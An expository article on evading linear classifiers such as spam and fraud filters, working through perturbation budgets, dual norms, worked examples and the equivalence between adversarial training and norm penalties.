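# Evasion of linear classifiers and the realism of perturbation budgets

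## Linear filters and the smallest change that passes them

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of measurements, called features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, sums the products and compares the total with a threshold. A linear mail filter adds points for words and formatting that appear mostly in spam. A fraud detector might add points for a large payment or for a purchase far from the cardholder's home.

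Evasion occurs when an attacker, such as a spammer or fraudster, changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier passes it. The difficulty depends on how much the attacker can change. Calculating the danger, or training a filter against it, requires expressing that limit as a number, called the perturbation budget. For a linear classifier, the smallest change that evades it then takes a single division to calculate. Whether the budget resembles what real spammers and fraudsters do is a harder question that can't be answered with algebra.

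The open-source mail filter SpamAssassin is a convenient example because its weights are public. Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file* lists hundreds of rules, each of which checks a message for one thing, and the points each rule adds. The rule DEAR_WINNER adds 3.099 points and GUARANTEED_100_PERCENT adds 2.699 in three of the file's four sets of weights. (The four sets are for running the filter with its Bayes and network tests on or off, as Egressif explains in an online guide to spam filtering.) A message that triggers only these two rules totals 5.798, above the default threshold of 5.0. If the spammer rewrites the greeting, the total drops to 2.699 and the message goes through. Weights can also be negative. When the network tests are on, a sender certified by the company Validity gets 5 points off, which equals the default threshold.

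In symbols, x is the list of features, w the list of weights, and w·x the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . Moving the threshold to the other side gives the score

g(x) = w·x + b,

with b = −5 for SpamAssassin's default, and the filter flags whatever scores above zero. (Exact ties make no practical difference; here a score of zero passes.) The true label y is +1 for malicious inputs and −1 for legitimate ones. The margin is the label times the score, y·g(x). It is positive when the classifier gets the example right, and a large positive margin means that the score would have to move a long way before the decision flipped.

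Each SpamAssassin feature records whether a rule fired. A fraud detector's raw features have different units, such as dollars, kilometres and payments per hour, so its builder will usually standardise them by subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised value of 2 then means two standard deviations above average, whatever the original unit.

An operator chooses the threshold separately from the weights. Lowering it catches more spam but also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate messages that the filter flags. SpamAssassin's maintainers fit their generated scores to give roughly one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages at the default threshold. Published experiments can allow a much higher rate. Lowd and Meek fixed theirs at 10% in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), partly because the volunteers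 who had labelled their Hotmail messages made mistakes or disagreed about what spam was. An evasion result means little without the false positive rate, because an operator can make any filter harder to evade by letting it block more legitimate mail.

Linear mail filters are old, but people still maintain them. Apache SpamAssassin released version 4.0.2 on 30 August 2025 and reports continuous rule updates. A code change of 29 November contains new scores for the active rules (Apache SpamAssassin, 2025). Egressif names SpamAssassin and Rspamd as the two engines a sender is most likely to meet, though this is an impression rather than a count.

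Card issuers have good reason to keep their weights private, so the evidence on payments and accounts is more indirect. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) names logistic regression and support vector machines (which need not be linear) as examples of the kind of model that most predictive systems use. It also lists financial applications among the targets of published evasion attacks. This makes linear fraud scoring plausible but doesn't show that any particular bank uses it. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) gives practical reasons to choose linear classifiers: low processing time and memory use, which matter on phones and embedded devices, and decisions that a person can interpret.

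### Three ways to get the weights

Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the linear support vector machine look like quite different methods, but all of them end in a weighted sum.

Naive Bayes starts from counting. Suppose that word i appears in a share pᵢ of spam and a share qᵢ of legitimate mail. The "naive" assumption is that words occur independently of one another within each class, so the odds that a message is spam are the overall odds of spam multiplied by one ratio per word. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. A word that is present contributes log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and a word that is absent contributes log((1−pᵢ)/(1−qᵢ)). With xᵢ = 1 for present and 0 for absent, the weight is the difference between the two:

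wᵢ = log[ pᵢ(1−qᵢ) / (qᵢ(1−pᵢ)) ],

and everything that does not depend on the message goes into b. A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight of about +1.42. Swap the percentages and it gets −1.42, which makes it a word worth adding to a spam message. (The reduction works for yes-or-no features like these. With continuous features whose spread differs between the classes, naive Bayes can produce squared terms, and the score is no longer linear.)

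Logistic regression, also called maximum entropy in the text-classification literature, models the log-odds of spam directly as w·x + b instead of deriving them from counts. Lowd and Meek note that naive Bayes and logistic regression both use weights and a threshold but differ in the criterion that training optimises. Naive Bayes fits the whole distribution of messages, while logistic regression fits only the probability of the label given the message. It is trained by minimising the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), summed over the training examples.

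The linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the same g(x) with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin). The loss is zero when an example's margin is at least 1 and rises by one for each unit the margin falls below 1. The standard version also adds a norm penalty, a multiple of the size of w.

The hinge and logistic losses are similar. At a margin of −2, a clear mistake, the hinge loss is 3 and the logistic loss is about 2.13. At a margin of 6, the hinge loss is zero and the logistic loss is about 0.002. Neither loss increases as the margin increases, so an attacker who wants to increase a linear classifier's loss as much as possible can ignore which of the two trained it and push the margin down as far as the budget permits.

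The filters can differ in how easy they are to evade, even though they share a formula. On a test set of 10,000 Hotmail messages, Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than their naive Bayes filter at the same false positive rate. It also placed much larger weights on some individual features, which matters a good deal for how easily it can be evaded.

### What the attacker controls and knows

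NIST separates attacks by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with training, for example by inserting or altering training examples, so that the classifier learns the wrong weights. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes only the input to a classifier whose weights are already fixed. A spam filter that learns from user reports can face both. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that some of their Hotmail volunteers may have maliciously mislabelled messages, which would be poisoning. A spammer who adds harmless words to an advertisement to get it past the trained filter is carrying out an evasion attack.

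NIST's second distinction is how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing except perhaps the answers to test queries, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Spammers trying to evade SpamAssassin are close to white-box attackers because anyone can download the score file, although administrators can override the scores on their own servers.

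Lowd and Meek's experiments show how much knowledge of the filter helps a spammer. A spammer with no feedback, who picked words by comparing public texts with a spam archive, had to add 149 words to get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 9 words, though finding them took about 69,000 queries.

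The following calculation assumes a white-box attacker, who knows every weight. NIST gives the usual reason, which is to test a system against the worst case, and Demontis and colleagues make the same choice in their experiments. The assumption is also useful to an auditor, because if this attacker cannot evade the filter with a change of a given size, neither can anyone who knows less.

### Measuring a change and its effect on the score

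Write δ for the change, so that the attacker submits x + δ in place of x. A norm assigns δ a single size. Three of them do most of the work in this field:

- The ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, adds up the absolute changes to all features.
- The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of squares.
- The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

The change δ = (3, 0, −4) has ℓ1 size 7, ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ∞ size 4. A norm ball is the set of all changes whose size is at most some radius ε. With two features, it is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

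The choice of norm reflects an assumption about the attacker. Demontis and colleagues associate ℓ1 with sparse attacks, where effort depends on how many features change, as when a spammer wants to alter as few words as possible, and ℓ2 with dense attacks, such as slightly blurring many pixels in an image. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much each feature can change but not how many features can change, which makes it a poor fit for someone editing an email by hand. In their standard form, none of the three norms accounts for some features being harder to change than others.

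Because the classifier is linear, the effect of a change on the score does not depend on where the input started:

g(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ + b = g(x) + w·δ.

The remaining step is to find how negative w·δ can get inside the ball, which we can do with the dual norm. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition of the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, as the largest value of w·δ over all changes δ of norm at most one, so it measures how far one unit of change can push the score.

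For each of the three norms it has a simple form, which follows from working out the attacker's best move with one unit to spend:

- Under an ℓ∞ budget every feature may move by one, so the attacker moves each in whichever direction helps, and the total effect is |w₁| + |w₂| + … . The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1.
- Under an ℓ1 budget the features share a single unit. Spending any of it on a feature with less than the largest weight wastes effort, so all of it goes on the heaviest feature, and the effect is the largest |wᵢ|. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞.
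- Under an ℓ2 budget the best direction is parallel to w itself (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the effect is ‖w‖₂. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

If δ has norm at most ε, then δ/ε has norm at most one, so w·(δ/ε) is at most ‖w‖\* and w·δ is at most ε‖w‖\*. The same bound holds for decreases, because a norm ball that contains δ also contains −δ. A change of norm at most ε therefore moves the score by at most ε‖w‖\*, and some change in the ball moves it by that amount.

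For a malicious input with a positive score, the attacker needs a decrease of g(x). No change with ε‖w‖\* below g(x) can deliver one, and the best change with ε‖w‖\* equal to g(x) just does. Hence

smallest evading change = g(x) / ‖w‖\*.

The formula is older than most work on adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm to find planes that separate two sets of points. Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, credit him with apparently the first explicit use of the distance formula for linear classification, but note that it had been derived earlier in other settings. Huang and colleagues later applied the same formula to neural networks by replacing the network with its linear approximation near the input, which gives an approximate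 answer instead of the exact one available for a linear classifier.

A large change does not always evade a linear classifier. According to a lemma in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), a change δ works exactly when it pushes the score towards the wrong side and |w·δ| divided by the dual norm of w exceeds the distance to the boundary. Any part of the change that adds nothing to w·δ has no effect. For example, a spammer can rewrite half a message and still fail to evade the filter if it puts no weight on the words that changed.

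### A filter with three features

Take a filter with weights w = (2, 1, 2) and b = −4, and a malicious input whose standardised features are x = (2, 2, 2). The features could be the number of links, the share of capital letters and the count of money words in an email, or three measurements of a card payment. The score is

2·2 + 1·2 + 2·2 − 4 = 6,

so the filter flags it. The weights have ℓ1 norm 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, ℓ2 norm √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 and ℓ∞ norm 2. Dividing 6 by each gives the three distances.

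| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of w | Smallest evading change | A change that achieves it | Features afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 5 | 1.2 | (−1.2, −1.2, −1.2) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) |
| ℓ2 | 3 | 2 | (−1.33, −0.67, −1.33) | (0.67, 1.33, 0.67) |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 3 | (−3, 0, 0) | (−1, 2, 2) |

Each of the three altered inputs scores exactly zero. Under ℓ∞ every feature moves by the same amount, including the light one in the middle, because moving it is free as long as no feature moves further than 1.2. Under ℓ2 each feature moves in proportion to its weight. Under ℓ1 a single heavy feature does all the work. (The first and third weights tie, so lowering the third by 3, or both by 1.5, does equally well.)

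The sizes in the column 1.2, 2, 3 are measured in different norms, so they do not rank the attackers. The ℓ∞ solution, measured in ℓ1, has size 3.6, which is larger than the 3 that the ℓ1 attacker needs. The attackers can be compared by how much each lowers the score with a given budget. With a radius of 1.5 in each norm, the ℓ∞ attacker can lower the score by 7.5, which is enough to pass the filter. The ℓ2 attacker can lower it by 4.5, leaving a score of 1.5, and the ℓ1 attacker can lower it by 3, leaving a score of 3. A certificate of robustness to "changes of size 1.5" is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the norm.

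The raw score is no better as a measure of safety. Doubling w and b doubles our example's score to 12, but it also doubles every dual norm, so the attacker still needs the same changes. Mangasarian's formulation prevents this rescaling by requiring the dual norm of w to equal 1, so that the score equals the distance. An auditor needs a similar normalization before comparing two filters by how far above the threshold they score spam.

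The number of features also matters, but its effect depends heavily on the norm. Suppose a filter has 200 features, each with weight 1, and a message again scores 6. An ℓ1 attacker has to make a total change of 6. An ℓ2 attacker has to move the message a distance of 6/√200, or about 0.42. An ℓ∞ attacker has to shift each feature by only 0.03, because the 200 small shifts add up. According to Huang and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that this sort of linear behaviour in high dimensions was one reason neural networks are so easy to fool with small perturbations.

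Many real mail features cannot change by a fraction such as 0.03. In the SpamAssassin message described earlier, the total was 0.798 above the threshold, and the heavier of the two rules was worth 3.099. If the spammer can only tone down those two rules, the ℓ1 formula gives about 0.26 of a rule. A rule either fires or does not, so the true minimum is one rule. With yes-or-no features, the best attack is to make the available changes in order of how much each lowers the score, starting with the largest reduction, until the message passes. The formula then gives a lower bound on the number of changes.

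Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights of both their filters so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On this scale, the largest weight, ignoring sign, was 0.1329 in the naive Bayes filter and 0.6346 in the maximum entropy filter. Dividing 1 by each weight and rounding up shows that at least eight features of the median message must change to get past naive Bayes, and at least two to get past maximum entropy. Spammers with query access needed well over these minimums to get half of the blocked spam through, at 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy. The maximum entropy filter took fewer changes to evade on both measures, although it caught more ordinary spam.

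## Training against the worst case and when it equals a norm penalty

Ordinary training gives a filter no reason to be hard to evade, because it minimises the loss on the training messages exactly as the builder collected them. Adversarial training minimises something else: the loss on those messages after an attacker has changed them as harmfully as the budget allows. With m training examples, the builder solves

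minimise over w and b: max over allowed changes δ₁, …, δₘ of Σᵢ loss( yᵢ·g(xᵢ + δᵢ) ).

The attacker moves second and knows w and b, so this is the white-box attacker of the previous section. The inner maximum has a formula for a linear classifier, whereas for a neural network it usually has none and the builder has to search for bad changes. Depending on the loss and on how the training examples share the budget, the linear classifier's formula can be the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty, which is close to what SVM software already minimises.

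### A budget for every example

Suppose first that the attacker may move every training example by up to ε at the same time. Each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so the maximisation splits into m separate problems. In each of them the attacker wants the lowest margin within reach, which is the old margin minus ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm. The worst-case hinge loss of one example is

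max(0, 1 − margin + ε‖w‖\*).

Ginodi (2010), in *Gaussian Robust Classification*, derives this for the ℓ2 ball and presents it as a well-studied result. Ginodi's training algorithm fits an ordinary SVM, simulates an attack by pushing every training point a distance ε towards the wrong side, refits on the displaced points and repeats until nothing changes. The formula is convex in w and b, so a general convex solver can instead minimise the sum directly, without simulating attacks.

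The term ε‖w‖\* differs from an ordinary norm penalty because it is inside the max. An example with a margin below 1 adds the full ε‖w‖\* to the loss, and one with a margin between 1 and 1 + ε‖w‖\* adds part of it. An example with a margin of at least 1 + ε‖w‖\* adds nothing, even if the attacker moves it. The pressure towards small weights therefore comes only from examples whose loss the attacker can raise. It fades as training moves examples away from the threshold, and disappears if the two classes are far enough apart.

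The derivation lets the attacker move legitimate examples too, which a spammer has no reason to do. Including ε‖w‖\* only in the losses of malicious examples fixes this. Training then tends to raise scores overall, because only the spam needs an extra margin, and the false positive rate is likely to rise as well. A comparison of the two versions should use thresholds at which both block the same share of legitimate mail.

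### One budget for the whole training set

Now suppose that the attacker has a single total c to spend across the training set, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ is at most c. This is the pooled budget. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the worst-case total hinge loss is then

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − marginᵢ) + c‖w‖\*,

provided the training data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every training example right. (The journal version came out in 2009, and Xu and colleagues note that Bertsimas and Fertis found the linear result independently.) The penalty is now outside the loss and applies in full however well the classifier does. The equality holds at every w and b, so the two training problems have the same solutions.

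The first half of the proof shows that the attacker can raise the total hinge loss by at most c‖w‖\*. Suppose the attacker perturbs example i by cᵢ. Its hinge loss is then at most max(0, 1 − marginᵢ + cᵢ‖w‖\*). Adding a non-negative amount inside the max raises the result by no more than that amount, so the loss rises by at most cᵢ‖w‖\*. The cᵢ sum to at most c, so the total rise is at most c‖w‖\*. This half needs no assumption about the data.

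The second half of the proof has to produce an attack that does this much damage, and for this Xu and colleagues need the data to be non-separable. Then, whatever w and b the builder picks, at least one training example is on the wrong side. Its hinge loss is already positive, so each unit of lost margin adds exactly one unit of loss. The attacker uses the whole budget c to move that one example in the worst direction. This lowers its margin by c‖w‖\* and raises its loss by the same amount, so the attack reaches the upper bound from the first half.

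For a particular w and b the argument only needs an example with a margin of 1 or less. Separable data can fail to supply one. Take a single feature with b fixed at zero, a spam message at x = 2, a legitimate message at x = −2, and a pooled budget of 1. With w = 1 both margins are 2. The attacker can pull one of them down to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero, so the worst-case loss is zero, and the same goes for any larger w. The penalised problem adds |w| to the ordinary hinge loss and has its minimum at w = 0.5. At that weight the worst-case loss is 0.5, so the penalised solution does not solve the robust problem. (Both put the boundary at x = 0 here, so they classify alike. What differs is the weights.)

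The theorem extends beyond the pooled budget because an attack on a single example already reaches the maximum. Xu and colleagues prove it for any set of allowed changes that includes every single-example attack of size c and stays within the pooled budget. An attacker who may change one message in the whole training set by c does exactly as much damage as one who may spread c over all of them, so an auditor who knows only the penalty can't tell which attacker it represents.

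The theorem also assumes that the attacker can change both legitimate and malicious examples. If the attacker can change only spam, they need a spam message with a margin of 1 or less. Non-separability doesn't guarantee one, because the misclassified example might be a legitimate message. For example, if a filter gives all its training spam a margin well above 1 and misclassifies only newsletters, the penalty overstates what the spammer can do.

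### The same three examples under both budgets

Three training examples with margins 3, 0.5 and −0.2 show the difference. Let ‖w‖\* = 1, so one unit of change removes one unit of margin. The last column shows one of the pooled attacker's best plans, which puts the whole budget on the third example.

| Margin | Plain hinge loss | Per-example budget of 0.5 | Pooled budget of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
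| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Both attackers have 1.5 units in total. The per-example attacker can use only 0.5 on each example, so a third of its total goes to the safe example, where it lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5 without adding any loss. The pooled attacker uses that third on examples where it raises the loss, so it causes a higher loss overall. When the totals are equal, a pooled budget always gives at least as high a loss as a per-example budget, because the pooled attacker can copy any per-example attack.

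This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, who call per-example budgets overly conservative, but they are comparing equal radii. If the builder believes that some example might move by as much as c, without knowing which one, a per-example budget has to let all m examples move by c at once. The total is then mc, and the resulting penalty can be as large as mc‖w‖\*. Giving each of the three examples a budget of 1.5 brings the margins to 1.5, −1 and −1.7 and the total loss to 4.7, against 3.2 for the pooled budget. With 10,000 training examples, the penalty's coefficient could be up to 10,000 times larger than with the pooled budget.

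Whether a per-example budget is too conservative depends on where the changes come from. For random measurement noise it probably is, since noise rarely shifts every example in its worst direction at once. Xu and colleagues cite 2007 results by Trafalis and Gilbert in which a norm-penalised classifier often did better than a per-example robust one on this kind of noise. With spam, however, a thousand spammers can each rewrite their own message without reducing how much the others can change theirs. The per-example budget therefore describes evasion more naturally, even though the pooled budget gives the familiar norm penalty.

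### Logistic loss and weight decay

The per-example argument carries over to the logistic loss without change, because that loss also falls as the margin grows. The worst case for one example is

log(1 + e^(−margin + ε‖w‖\*)).

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) gives the ℓ2 version for general losses. If the loss is convex, the worst case always shifts the score as far as possible in one direction or the other.

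The pooled argument doesn't carry over. It relied on an example whose loss rises by exactly one for each unit of margin lost, and the slope of the logistic loss is always less than one, however badly the classifier gets the example wrong. The upper half of the proof still works, so the norm penalty is a ceiling that the attacker approaches without reaching. The attacker's best plan is to spend everything on the example with the lowest margin, where the curve is steepest. For the three examples above, the total losses are:

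| | Hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.7 | 1.32 |
| Per-example budget of 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.88 |
| Pooled budget of 1.5 | 3.2 | 2.39 |
| No attack, plus a penalty of 1.5‖w‖\* | 3.2 | 2.82 |

The last two rows agree for the hinge loss but differ by 0.43 for the logistic loss. Applying the SVM theorem to penalised logistic regression overstates the attack that the penalty corresponds to.

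In 2015 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared adversarial training with ℓ1 weight decay, the usual machine learning name for an ℓ1 norm penalty. Under an ℓ∞ budget the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, so adversarial training puts ε‖w‖₁ inside the logarithm, while weight decay adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside it. If ε‖w‖₁ = 0.5, adversarial training adds almost exactly 0.5 to the loss for an example with a margin of −10, but only about 0.00003 for an example with a margin of 10. Weight decay with the same coefficient adds 0.5 per example in both cases.

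Weight decay is therefore the more pessimistic of the two, and the difference is extreme on easily separated data. If some classifier labels every training example correctly and keeps it further than ε from the boundary, scaling up all the weights drives the worst-case logistic loss towards zero. Adversarial training then puts no limit on the weights, while weight decay still shrinks them. On harder data, where many examples stay near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, both methods push the weights down and the results can be much more similar.

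### Moving probability instead of examples

For a third kind of attacker, the norm penalty is exact for both losses, whether or not the data are separable. This attacker changes the distribution of the data. The training set defines a distribution that puts probability 1/m on each of its m examples. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. The version of order p averages the p-th power of the distance and then takes the p-th root. The attacker may choose any distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution but may not change labels. The builder minimises the expected loss under the worst such choice, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation.

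The extra freedom lets the attacker split a pile. Suppose ρ = 0.5 in the example above and the attacker moves 1% of the total probability, taken from the third pile, by 50 units. The average distance is 0.5, as allowed. The logistic loss on that 1% rises from 0.80 to 50.2, which raises the expected loss by 0.494. Moving 0.1% by 500 units raises it by 0.4994. As the fragment gets smaller and the distance longer, the increase approaches ρ‖w‖\* = 0.5, because the logistic loss is nearly a straight line with slope one far on the wrong side of the boundary.

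A duality formula that Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, state for general losses shows that the attacker can't do better. The formula replaces the limit ρ by a price for each unit of distance moved. If the price is below ‖w‖\*, moving probability far enough in the worst direction earns unlimited profit. At ‖w‖\* or above, no move pays, because neither the hinge nor the logistic loss ever rises faster than that. The right price is therefore ‖w‖\*, and the worst expected loss is

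average loss + ρ‖w‖\*.

Over three examples, this adds a total of 1.5‖w‖\*, which gives 3.2 for the hinge loss and 2.82 for the logistic loss, matching the bottom row of the table. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used dual forms of this kind in *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2019), and Stefansson and colleagues list regularised logistic regression and SVMs among the methods that other researchers have since connected to this family. The per-example budget also belongs to this family. It is the order-infinity version, which limits the longest move instead of the average, and Stefansson and colleagues say it coincides with adversarial training under mild conditions.

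The exact equality depends on unrealistic changes to the mail. The worst distribution leaves nearly all mail unchanged and moves a vanishingly small fraction of it an enormous distance. If the features are standardised, a value of 500 is 500 standard deviations from the average, and a feature that records whether a word is present can't exceed 1. When features are bounded, mail can't be moved that far, and the penalty is again only an upper bound. That may be good enough for a builder who wants protection, but it doesn't describe well what a spammer does.

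### Regression, where mismatched norms break the equality

The link between worst cases and penalties is older in regression, where the classifier's labels give way to numbers y and the attacker tries to enlarge the residuals, y − Xβ, by altering the data matrix X. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied the question for least squares in 1997. Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, give the result in a general form. If the attacker may add any matrix whose squared entries sum to at most λ², the worst value of ‖y − Xβ‖₂ is

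‖y − Xβ‖₂ + λ‖β‖₂.

Separability doesn't matter here because the loss is the length of the residual vector, which has no flat region like the one in the hinge loss, where a small attack on a well-classified example leaves the loss unchanged. Least squares usually minimizes the square of that length, which Bertsimas and Copenhaver note requires a more complicated set of allowed changes.

Equality holds because the attacker can arrange the changes to stretch the residual vector along its own direction. This generally fails if λ limits each entry of the matrix separately. The most the attacker can do then is push every residual outwards by the same amount, λ‖β‖₁, without pushing the large residuals further than the small ones. For example, residuals of 3 and 4 form a vector of length 5. If λ‖β‖₁ = 1, the attacker can push them to 4 and 5, which gives a length of about 6.40. The norm penalty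 gives a slightly higher upper bound of 5 + √2, or about 6.41.

The gap is small here, but Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that the best general bounds in this setting put the penalty's coefficient anywhere between λ and √m·λ, which differ by a factor of 100 with 10,000 data points. They also prove that when the equality fails, the robust and penalised problems may have no solution in common however the coefficient is tuned, because the curve of penalised solutions need not touch the curve of robust solutions.

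Ribeiro and colleagues took up squared loss with a per-example budget in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023). Stefansson and colleagues repeat the closed form: the worst-case squared loss of an example is (|residual| + ε‖β‖\*)². Multiplied out, this is

residual² + 2ε|residual|·‖β‖\* + ε²‖β‖\*².

The middle term is a norm penalty that gets stronger as the residuals get larger. It is the regression counterpart of the hinge penalty that fades on safe examples. Sabelli finds a similar effect when stochastic gradient descent is used for adversarial least squares with an ℓ2 budget. Up to constant factors, the loss evolves as it would in ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty that both change during training. If training converges, the final weights are those of ridge regression (least squares with a squared ℓ2 penalty) at the penalty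 strength reached at convergence. The analysis assumes Gaussian data with a very large number of features, so it may be only a rough guide for a filter with a few hundred yes-or-no rules.

Stefansson and colleagues connect the pooled and per-example views. Their Wasserstein regression is adversarial training in which each example has its own budget, and the order p governs how unequal these budgets may be. At p = ∞, every example gets the same ε. At p = 2, the attacker can change examples with larger residuals more, and the method becomes the square-root Lasso, an established penalised regression method. In the example with residuals 3 and 4, the p = 2 attacker splits the changes in the ratio 3 to 4 and reaches the full 6.41. A practical advantage of the whole family is that the builder can set the radius for good prediction without knowing how noisy the data are. This radius is chosen to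 estimate β well from noisy observations, using no information about any attacker.

### What happens when the classifier uses a kernel

Many SVMs are linear only after a transformation. They map each input x to a long, possibly infinite, list of derived quantities Φ(x) and fit a linear classifier to those. A kernel function computes the products between these lists without writing the lists out. Xu and colleagues show that their theorem holds in this kernel space under the same condition, with a pooled budget on changes to Φ(x), but the condition is harder to meet there. With the Gaussian kernel, for example, the transformed training data are always separable, so the penalty is in general only an upper bound on the worst case.

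A spammer can edit x but cannot directly edit Φ(x). Xu and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of kernels, a small change to x makes only a small change to Φ(x). A classifier that withstands all changes of a given size in kernel space therefore also withstands small enough changes to the input. In an appendix, they claim a stronger result for kernels that depend only on the distance between two inputs and decrease with it. For these kernels, the worst change to x within radius c would do exactly as much damage as the worst change to Φ(x) within a corresponding radius.

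Forghani and Sadoghi Yazdi (2013), in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*, refuted the exact match with a counterexample. With a Gaussian kernel, every Φ(x) has length 1. If the weight vector w equals Φ(x) for some particular x, their product is 1, and no change to the input can increase it because every Φ vector has length 1. A change made directly in kernel space can stretch Φ(x) beyond length 1. If c is the distance at which the kernel has fallen to 0.5, the corresponding radius in kernel space is 1 and the product can reach 2, whereas the appendix theorem requires the two maxima to be equal.

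They traced the error to a step in which Xu and colleagues assumed that the transformed inputs come arbitrarily close to every point of the kernel space, but those inputs all lie within a fixed distance of the origin. Nothing else in the original paper used the appendix theorem, so the linear result and the one-way implication both stand. The counterexample is still useful to an auditor because it shows that a ball in kernel space contains points that don't correspond to any input, and a robust classifier is trained partly to withstand those points.

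### Mistaking a penalty for a budget or a guarantee

Builders usually choose the penalty by cross-validation, training with several coefficients and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out examples. Suppose this gives c = 5 for an SVM trained on 10,000 messages. By the theorem, training with this penalty is equivalent to training against an attacker who may move one training message by 5, or all of them by 0.0005 each. It doesn't follow that the filter is robust to changes of size 5, because nothing in the procedure measured what a spammer can do to an incoming message. Cross-validation measures accuracy on messages whose senders weren't reacting to this filter, and it would have produced a value for c even if nobody had ever tried to evade a filter.

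The budget implied by a penalty coefficient also depends on conventions unrelated to the attacker. If the software averages the loss over the m training examples instead of summing it, the same attacker corresponds to a coefficient m times smaller. Most SVM software also penalises the squared norm, (λ/2)‖w‖₂², whereas the theorem uses c‖w‖₂. The two give the same solution when c = λ‖ŵ‖₂, where ŵ is the fitted weight vector, because the penalties then have the same gradient at ŵ. With λ = 2 and a fitted norm of 3, the implied pooled budget is 6. If retraining on next month's mail with the same λ gives a fitted norm of 4, the implied budget rises to 8, even though the spammers may have done nothing new.

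More data widens the mismatch. Xu and colleagues prove that an SVM approaches the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, provided that the coefficient on the norm penalty falls slowly towards zero when the loss is averaged over the sample. A shrinking penalty suits ordinary accuracy, because a larger sample leaves less to guard against, but a spammer can edit a message just as freely however much mail the operator has collected.

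They do suggest ways to set c deliberately. A builder with a probability model of the disturbances can simulate their total size and use a high percentile, such as the 95th, or use the expected total, which works because the worst-case loss is linear in c. The builder could also split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other and measure how far apart they are. These methods are better founded than inferring the size of the disturbance from a c chosen by cross-validation, but all of them need data on the disturbance. Two halves of an old spam archive differ through ordinary variation rather than the deliberate edits of a spammer trying to evade the filter. Ginodi adds that c describes the data set as a whole, so it is hard to set from knowledge of a single example.

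The identity also does not guarantee robustness on new inputs, because it equates two objectives that are both computed from the training examples. A classifier that minimises the worst-case training loss can still give a new spam message a score barely above zero, and a tiny change will then get that message past the filter. Xu and colleagues do bound the error on future examples, by the average training hinge loss plus c‖w‖₂ plus a remainder that vanishes as the training set grows. The bound assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training set, and evasion violates that assumption. The bound can also require an impractical amount of data to be informative, because the proof divides the input space into small cells and needs enough examples to fill them evenly. For 100 features that each range from 0 to 1, and c = 1, there are 10¹⁰⁰ cells for each class, so the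 remainder is useless at any sample size that exists.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, give a further reason to separate training performance from robustness to new attacks. They study methods that fit their training data exactly, which can predict ordinary new data as well as any other method. They prove that these methods do worse than the best possible method under even slight attacks on future inputs, and that in some regimes more training data makes them less robust. Their setting is the estimation of smooth curves from noisy data, which differs considerably from linear spam filtering. They also cite a linear result by Donhauser and colleagues from 2021, in which regression without any penalty had a higher adversarial risk than penalised regression. That result supports using a penalty, but it doesn't establish what size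 of attack a given penalty will withstand.

An auditor can measure a linear filter's robustness without knowing how it was trained. The filter still flags a malicious message after any change of size ε if the message's original score is greater than ε‖w‖\*, whether the builder trained the filter against an attacker, with a norm penalty or with neither. If a filter flags 950 of 1,000 new spam messages and 700 of them score above ε‖w‖\*, its detection rate is 95% without an attack and 70% against the worst attack of size ε.

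## Choosing the penalty that fits the attacker

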